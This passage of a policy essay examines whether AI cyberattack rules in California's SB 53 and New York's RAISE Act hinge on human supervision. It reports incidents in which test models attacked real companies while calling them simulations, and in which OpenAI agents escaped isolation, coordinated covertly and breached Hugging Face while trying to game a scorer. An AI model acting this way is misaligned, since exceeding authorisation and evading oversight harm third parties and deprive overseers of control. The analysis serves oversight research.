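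The words "single incident" make the definition even harder to meet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed an earlier draft that July, in which the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That wording would clearly have allowed a court to add up the losses of all thirty targets. Legislators later deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". A court might still treat the campaign as one incident, since one group ran it with one system, but the deletion suggests that it should consider each intrusion separately. At least one victim would then have had to lose more than $1 billion alone.

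This fits badly with the condition about human supervision. Unsupervised attacks are dangerous in large part because one group can run so many of them. If a fully automated system stole $10 million from each of 500 companies, the losses would total $5 billion, but none of the thefts would reach the floor if each counted as a separate incident. A single devastating attack is the easiest way to reach the floor, but it is also the kind of attack in which attackers have the most reason to keep a person in charge.

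An attack can also satisfy the autonomy condition and still fall outside the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack by OpenAI's models that summer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called this a mistake. The law presumably did not apply because the harm was far too small.

The campaign could still count as evidence about future harm, because a catastrophic risk is a forecast. A developer assessing a similar model could ask what the same attackers might have done to a power grid. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the words "foreseeable" and "material" give companies flexibility, and two developers could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same campaign.

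### How the supervision condition entered the bill

SB 53 was California's second attempt at such a law. Newsom had vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. The treatment of cyberattacks changed considerably along the way:

| Version | Cyberattacks | Other crimes or harmful conduct |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | The model provides precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure | Limited human oversight, intervention or supervision |
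| SB 53, July 2025 | The model can "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | Limited human intervention |
| SB 53 as enacted | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | The same condition |

The first row follows the summary in ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Neither earlier version of the bill required a cyberattack to be autonomous. Under the July wording, the campaign would have involved a dangerous capability regardless of what the operators did. So would version A of the Northgate attack, where a skilled attacker does nearly everything and a model writes one program, though the harm floor would still have excluded that attack.

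The committee's analysis of the September version, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The list includes the narrowing of "various definitions", but the committee does not explain the new condition on cyberattacks. It comes closest to an explanation when it says that frontier models can commit crimes because they can operate "with minimal or no human prompting".

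That phrase fits the campaign better than the statute's wording does. Once an operator had entered a target, Claude needed little prompting to work through a phase. But a person can still supervise an agent that needs no prompting, by watching it and stopping it if necessary. The Assembly committee also warned that state-sponsored groups could use AI for large-scale attacks, so it evidently had this kind of attacker in mind when it considered the bill.

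### Whether brief approvals are meaningful

The approvals matter legally only if an attack reaches the harm floor. In a version of the Northgate attack that does, the attackers want to cause damage. Northgate maintains some of its customers' pumps remotely, and the agent uses the stolen password to reach a water utility and shut off its disinfection. Sixty people become seriously ill. As in version B, a person approves the break-in, the use of the password and the final step. Those approvals, if meaningful, take the attack outside the cyberattack clause, which would otherwise cover it.

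SB 53 defines "property" and "deploy" but not "meaningful", "oversight" or "cyberattack". The clause covers an attack only if there was no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision, so anyone arguing that an attack falls outside it need only point to one of the three.

The 2025 approvals were arguably a formality. In Anthropic's timed examples, operators spent only minutes reviewing hours of Claude's work, too little time to check summaries that were sometimes wrong. Claude chose the techniques, and the operators may often have just agreed to what it proposed. Anthropic's post described the attack as running "without substantial human intervention", and "substantial" seems to differ little from "meaningful".

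On the other hand, how long a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. A judge may approve a search warrant in five minutes, but the police can't search without it. The campaign's operators had to validate Claude's results and decided whether each attack continued, and at least sometimes they sent Claude back with new directions. Those who think these decisions mattered can quote Anthropic too, since Graham told Congress that the attack still needed a human operator at several points.

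The second argument is stronger for the campaign as a whole. The operators made four to six decisions per target, any of which could have stopped the attack, and on any ordinary reading that is more than "no meaningful" supervision. This conclusion could change if complete logs showed that the operators approved every request within seconds and never changed anything.

The answer may also depend on whether "conduct" in the clause means the whole attack or one part of it. In Anthropic's database example, Claude created a hidden account and downloaded data before a person reviewed anything. Suppose the agent in the water example accidentally shuts off the disinfection while exploring, when the operator has approved only the use of the password. A court would find human approvals if it looked at the whole attack, but none if it looked only at the step that made people ill. The second approach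 would match the harm to its cause more closely, and SB 53 requires the harm to arise from an incident involving the unsupervised conduct, but the text doesn't settle which approach applies.

### Whose supervision counts

In AI safety, oversight usually means that someone is trying to prevent harm. SB 53 uses the word this way elsewhere, when it requires developers to consider whether a model might circumvent "oversight mechanisms" inside the company. If the cyberattack clause uses it the same way, an attacker's approvals are irrelevant, because a person who approves the poisoning of a water supply isn't protecting anyone from the agent. The law's opening findings also mention AI-enabled hacking as a possible catastrophic risk and refer to "malicious uses" as well as malfunctions.

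The text better supports the view that any human counts. The clause refers to "human" oversight without qualification, whereas the next item on the list specifies the control of a model's "developer or user", so legislators evidently knew how to specify whose control mattered. The comparison with crimes "committed by a human" also suggests they were thinking of a model that takes the criminal's place. When a person directs the attack, existing criminal law already allows that person to be punished, at least in principle, though a prosecutor would struggle to reach a Chinese state-sponsored group.

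The drafting history supports the same reading. If an attacker's supervision did not count, the clause could cover almost any attack in which a model did some of the hacking, even if a skilled person directed every command. That would restore much of the scope of the "assist in a cyberattack" wording that legislators had removed. Counting only the developer's oversight would also be perverse, because Anthropic could argue that its own monitoring of Claude, which continued throughout the campaign and eventually caught the attackers, put the campaign outside the definition.

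An attacker's supervision therefore probably counts as supervision under the clause. The clause describes a model that commits a crime by itself reasonably well, but it is a poor way to identify attacks that AI has made more dangerous. In the water example, the same sixty people would be ill even if someone had approved each stage.

### Adding a nominal approver

The word "meaningful" is presumably there so that an attack doesn't fall outside the clause just because a person nominally supervises it. Someone who presses "yes" all day without reading would not count. But a more attentive approver can still make almost no difference. A junior operator might read every summary, understand about half of it, and have orders to stop if anything looks wrong. That operator has real authority over the attack, and a court could easily call the supervision meaningful, but they might stop only one attack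 in fifty.

SB 53 puts duties on developers, not attackers, so attackers have no legal reason to make an attack look supervised. The problem is that developers make the first decision about whether an incident qualifies. A coding agent that asks permission before every command can collect hundreds of approvals in one attack. Its developer could cite them as evidence of supervision without knowing whether anyone had read the requests.

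The penalties are only a limited check. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that honestly regards four approvals as meaningful would be fairly safe. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed, so outsiders may never learn how a particular company read the clause.

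A more useful test would be what the approver changed. If a developer's logs contain no refusals, corrections or new instructions from the approver, the developer could presume that the supervision was not meaningful unless it had evidence of checks made elsewhere. A nominal approver would then rarely be enough to take an attack outside the clause. The test would still exclude attacks in which skilled people made good use of a model, because SB 53 intentionally excludes those.

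### Commentary and guidance

Legal commentators have mostly restated the clause, and their shorter versions change its meaning. The law firm Davis Polk describes conduct "without meaningful human intervention", which leaves out oversight and supervision. Under that version, an operator who watched the whole attack but never stepped in might not count. Another law firm, Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, shortens the condition to "no human oversight". Without the word "meaningful", even a careless approval would take an attack outside the clause. (Both firms were writing about New York's law, which uses the same wording as California's.)

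The statute requires both the harm threshold and one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a bigger mistake by listing the threshold as an alternative to the conduct. On that reading, any unsupervised cyberattack would be a catastrophic risk even if it did no damage.

California does not appear to have issued official guidance on what "meaningful" means, and its Office of Emergency Services has little power to do so. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that SB 53 gives the agency no broad rulemaking authority. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers. Changing the cyberattack clause would take new legislation, and a court would have to settle any serious dispute about its meaning.

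There has been political pressure for wider changes. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) describes a September order that revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047 after a series of incidents with rogue AI. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. It is unclear whether any of this will affect the cyberattack clause.

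### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act has the same harm floor and human oversight condition as California's law, according to the text of the amendments in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also lets the state's Department of Financial Services make rules as needed, so New York could define "meaningful" without waiting for a court. DWT points out that both states' laws could face a federal challenge under the Trump administration's policy against state regulation of AI.

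The original RAISE Act might have made the campaign reportable. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that a reportable "safety incident" included an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The harm itself did not have to occur. A state-sponsored group's successful use of Claude against government agencies could arguably have been such evidence, although critical harm had its own conditions, including a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amendments replaced this with California's approach, under which the campaign would not be reportable.

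### The European Union's Code of Practice

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code treats cyber offence as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. Its definition, which METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) restates, covers risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. A model can create this risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers or by significantly increasing the potential impact of their operations.

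The Code's unit of hazard is uplift, meaning that a model helps less skilled people attack or helps any attacker do more damage. The model does not have to act alone, so the approvals in the water example would not affect whether the risk falls under the Code. The definition sets no fixed threshold for deaths or dollar losses, but the harm must be large in scale.

The campaign fits the second half of the definition, increasing the potential impact of attacks, better than the first, lowering the barrier to entry. Its operators already belonged to a state-sponsored group and had built their own attack system, so Claude probably didn't lower the barrier much for them. But the tenfold saving of labour that Graham estimated would be a significant increase in potential impact. Someone could object that a handful of successful intrusions with familiar techniques is neither large-scale nor sophisticated.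 That objection is about how bad the attacks were. Under California's definition, the argument would also have to cover how closely people supervised them.

The Code's term "significantly" is at least as vague as "meaningful", and a company has to estimate what attackers could have done without its model. But under the Code, extra human help does not make an attack less of a concern.

### METR's autonomous-attack tiers

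Companies that sign the Code still have to turn its broad definition into tiers they can apply to a model. METR's example framework, written as if by an imaginary AI developer, shows one way to do this. METR stresses that the example is not necessarily an ideal framework and that the Code does not prescribe the tiers.

In the version of 13 August 2025, METR gave cyber offence a single tier. A model reaches it if it can "autonomously execute damaging cyberattacks" for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. In practice, METR tests whether the model can solve hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate. The next version, dated 18 November, keeps this tier and adds a second for sophisticated attack campaigns that last several days, for which the test uses 40-hour challenges. Anthropic had published its report five days earlier, but a revision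 this long was probably under way before then.

So METR's draft tiers require autonomy, even though the definition it began with doesn't. One likely reason is that evaluators can score the hours test by counting how many challenges a model solves, whereas uplift is harder to measure. METR says it is concerned that automating work that now requires skilled teams would make attacks more frequent and larger. But much of that danger arises before automation is complete, as the campaign's tenfold saving of labour shows.

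The attackers' model was probably well below the first tier. AISI estimated the limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was probably at least as capable, at 16 minutes with 80 percent reliability. The limit at 50 percent reliability would be longer, but would have to be 30 times longer to reach eight hours. This comparison is rough because AISI used a small token budget. By 2026, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview had probably passed the first tier, since it finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in more than half of its attempts.

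Under METR's draft, a company would owe safeguards only after its model could carry out long attacks by itself, but these safeguards would have been useful well before then. For the first tier, they include identity checks on users who want advanced hacking help, monitoring for criminal use, and bans. For the second, they include usage limits that "prevent sustained campaign-style operations". Such limits would have hindered a group that kept up its activity across many accounts, whether or not its operators approved each stage.

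In both versions, METR suggests in a bracketed comment that companies could define tiers "focused on cyber offence uplift rather than full automation" and refers them to the framework by Rodriguez and colleagues. The November version adds that a company may need several tiers for one risk, such as one for help to novices and another for help to experts. The 2025 campaign would belong in the tier for experts. To place a model there, a developer would need to measure how much more a skilled team can do with it when the team uses custom software and spends a few minutes of human attention on each target, as the attackers did.

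## Incidents with more and with less human direction

A few months before the 2025 campaign, a criminal used Claude to extort money from organisations. According to Anthropic, the criminal directed Claude more closely than the spies later did. In 2026, AI models under test broke into real companies' systems that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents help show which attacks a rule about human supervision would catch.

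### The "vibe hacking" extortion case

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

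The operator set the aim but did not start with a list of victims. Claude scanned the internet for vulnerable systems, and the operator targeted those it found. The operator also wrote a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consulted in every session. The file contained a cover story, preferred methods and rules for ranking targets. The plan was therefore partly the operator's and partly Claude's. Claude did most of the technical work, chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic does not say who checked the results.

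In its November report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic judged the extortion case less autonomous because people had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". It also noted that the extortionist began with already compromised network connections. In the espionage campaign, Claude found and exploited flaws itself, and people stepped in much less often.

The August report doesn't fit this ranking very well. It credits Claude with "both tactical and strategic decisions", whereas the November report attributes strategy to people. Claude decided what to steal in the extortion case, while an operator approved that choice in the espionage campaign. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in the extortion case. According to a simulated session summary in the August report, the operator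 had turned off confirmations. Someone counting formal approvals might well rank the extortion case as more autonomous.

Anthropic's ranking can still be right, because a person can direct an agent all day without the agent asking permission. If the attacker in version B of the Northgate example removed all three approvals but typed a new instruction every few minutes, the attack would have no approval points but a lot of human direction. Approval points show where an attack has to wait for a person, but they capture only part of what that person contributes.

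The extortion case may also have done more damage, since it apparently had more victims (17 or more, compared with a handful). Anthropic calls the espionage campaign larger, which is true of the number of targets (about thirty).

### Malicious campaigns of 2026

The operation in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report that most resembles the 2025 campaign was run by a Russian espionage group labelled GTG-20006. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

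AI agents built the group's phishing sites, ran commands inside victims' networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it. People made each targeting decision and otherwise stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. But scheduled jobs renewed the group's stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement.

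A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, after earlier breaking into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Anthropic describes two of the attacker's systems. In one, the attacker set the scope for each target, and agents looked for weaknesses and retested what they found. In the other, agents found and exploited flaws in live web applications without human supervision.

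Parts of these campaigns ran without human approval points that the 2025 campaign had. GTG-50020's second system required no approval before exploitation, and GTG-20006's scheduled jobs required none before each theft. It is less clear that any whole campaign ran this way. Anthropic does not say which of GTG-50020's systems attacked the thirty companies, or how many of those attacks succeeded.

An attack on thirty companies would probably have been possible even with the approvals. At the pace of version B of the Northgate attack, they would take 15 hours, which one person could fit into four days. Removing them would matter more to someone attacking hundreds of companies separately, but attackers can also reach hundreds of organisations through one supplier. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and took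 data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in that attack. A person who approved only the first break-in would in effect have approved 200 thefts, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of an attack's size.

Anthropic describes growing autonomy but says people still kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to make money from them. It also says that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", since a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

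Another company's report of an attack shows how easily a description can exaggerate autonomy. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (2026) reported the security company Sysdig's claim that an AI agent had carried out a ransomware operation from start to finish. The agent had encrypted and wiped a company's production database in the operation, which Sysdig called JadePuffer. But CyberScoop reported that the agent did not carry out every step, and according to UC Today's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*, Sysdig later clarified that a human operator had stayed involved in key stages.

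### Anthropic's four test incidents

In all these attacks, people chose the victims, or at least the kind of victim. In the test incidents of 2026, people told the models to attack a practice target, and the models went on to attack real ones.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In each case, a model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise that Irregular had built around a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompt also did not list which systems were part of the exercise. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no messages from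 a person.

| Model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that shared the fictional target's name; the model took credentials and user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A real security company's database, after 15 real systems installed a malicious package that the model had published | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
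| Internal research model | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | Anthropic has published only a preliminary assessment |

Anthropic first judged the three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. In September it revised that judgment, and it now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

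Anthropic based its new verdict partly on experiments in which it restarted the models from points within the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

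In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic found no sign that any model in the four incidents had a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions. An attack that nobody directed can therefore result from a hacking task, an open connection and a poorly defined target, even if the model has no plans of its own.

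Isolating the tests properly would have prevented these four incidents, but it would not prevent every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the four from a case at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that agents built on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions there in 10 of 122 runs. The agents created fake identities to try to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

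### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest of the test incidents began with an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent must exploit a flaw in a given piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. In July 2026, some of them found flaws in a shared software store that let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

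METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

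The agents orchestrated the work themselves. METR found that one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of them. The agents also developed conventions for pausing or vetoing a plan, creating something like approval points without people. In one exchange, an agent stopped because it doubted that it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued. An investigator who saw only a request, a pause and an approval might assume that a person had given the approval.

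OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It identified four causes: cheating on tests, persistence with seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. It did not check for cheating, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

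People at OpenAI were involved at some points. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and decided not to stop it. In early July they dealt with an outage that agents had caused, closed some of the routes the agents had used, and restarted the tests. But the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests, and nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. An alert on 19 July led to its discovery. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

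Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, correctly described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". But the company assumed that there was an attacker behind the agents, and wondered whether that attacker was using a hosted model or a downloadable one. It could not rule out human direction from the more than 17,000 events it had recorded, because agents working for a spy could have left much the same traces.

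### Who did each job

The table compares the incidents by the five jobs in an intrusion:

| Incident | Target | Orchestration | Technical work | Checking | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion case, 2025 | Person set the aim, scans found victims | Person and Claude | Mostly Claude | Not reported | Person gave directions; no fixed approvals reported |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People | Claude and the attackers' code | Mostly Claude | People | People |
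| GTG-20006, 2026 | People | Agents, in workflows that people refined | Mostly agents | Agents checked the malware | None for scheduled theft |
| GTG-50020's unsupervised system, 2026 | Person | Software and agents | Agents | Not reported | None before exploitation |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | People chose a fictional target, models chose real ones | Models | Models | Models | None |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents, informally |

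The last two rows show the only incidents in which people did none of the jobs in the attack on the real target. A test for the absence of human direction, such as California's supervision condition, therefore fits the accidents well but the deliberate campaigns badly, even those in which agents did nearly all the work.

This is partly because the models of 2025 needed help, but also because an intelligence service wants particular secrets from particular governments, and a careless break-in can expose its other operations or cause a diplomatic crisis. The Russian group used much more automation than the 2025 attackers seem to have had, and people still made its targeting decisions. With a better model, a spy agency may be able to check less of the technical work, but it would still have the same reasons to decide whom to spy on.

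Nobody directed the agents in the accidents because nobody knew there was an attack to direct. Anthropic's staff believed the model was offline, so they could not have approved an attack on a real company. A rule that applies only when no person is directing the agent will therefore tend to separate accidents from crimes more than it separates strong models from weak ones.

It also hasn't so far separated the more harmful attacks from the less harmful ones. Opus 4.7 gained access to several hundred rows of one company's production data, while the Russian group, with people choosing the targets, took hundreds of thousands of identity records. An undirected attack could go much worse than these accidents did, since the agents had no use for most of what they could reach. But the harm in the accidents depended on what the systems contained and how far the agents got into them, as well as on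 the lack of supervision.

Investigators can most easily establish that no person directed an attack when a developer's own model attacks someone during a test, because the developer has the full transcript and knows what its staff did. METR, for example, could read about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. When a criminal runs a downloadable model on private machines, investigators may have only the victim's logs, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that they won't be able to tell from those logs whether a person directed the attack.

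### Separate rules for loss of control and misuse

Defenders of such a test can reasonably reply that it would be meant to catch loss of control, where a model does something dangerous that nobody wanted, and that misuse such as espionage would need its own rule. OpenAI also separates the two dangers, describing the Hugging Face attack as a warning about loss of control and adding that others may use similar abilities deliberately. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that criminology has mostly studied AI as a tool for human offenders, a description that fits the 2025 campaign but not the attack on Hugging Face.

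The two dangers also call for different safeguards. OpenAI now trains its agents to stop safely when a task is impossible, and Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have helped. Neither measure would have done much to stop the 2025 spies, who chose their targets deliberately and wanted Claude to continue. Banning accounts and sharing information about attackers worked against the spies, but these measures don't restrain a developer's own test agents. Governments can also threaten a hostile state with sanctions, but no such adversary is involved when a test goes wrong.

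Yet the absence of human direction is an imperfect test even for loss of control. People had directed all the models in the accidents to hack something. Opus 4.7, told to attack a company with a certain name, attacked a real company with that name. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly write that no human directed the attack on Hugging Face itself, although people built the environment, granted the access and set the tasks. The failure in both cases was that the agents exceeded what the people responsible had authorised.

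A model can exceed its intended limits while a person is watching. An engineer might follow one of Anthropic's tests live, read every command and approve each stage, believing that the target is simulated. If the target is a real company, the engineer's supervision leaves it no better off, and the model is just as far outside its intended limits. A rule about loss of control would be better based on whether the model exceeded its authorisation than on whether a person supervised it. Under that rule, the engineer's mistaken approvals would not excuse the attack.

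A user's authorisation doesn't excuse misuse, since the operators in the 2025 campaign themselves approved steps in the attack. A misuse rule would have to be based on uplift instead. Such a rule could cover both the Russian campaign and the extortion case, even though the amount of human direction in them was very different.

The reply is also a weaker defense of existing rules. California's law lists a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control separately from cyberattacks, so the law's condition on cyberattacks is hard to explain as a rule about loss of control alone. A law whose only test for cyberattacks is the supervision test leaves out most misuse until someone writes the second rule.

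Some future attacks will probably need both the rules for misuse and the rules for loss of control. OpenAI's technical report warns that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. If a criminal launched such a group against Northgate and the agents then attacked a hospital the criminal had never heard of, the attack on Northgate would be misuse and the attack on the hospital would also be a loss of control. With separate rules, a developer could report both parts without first deciding whether the criminal's order counted as human direction of the whole incident.
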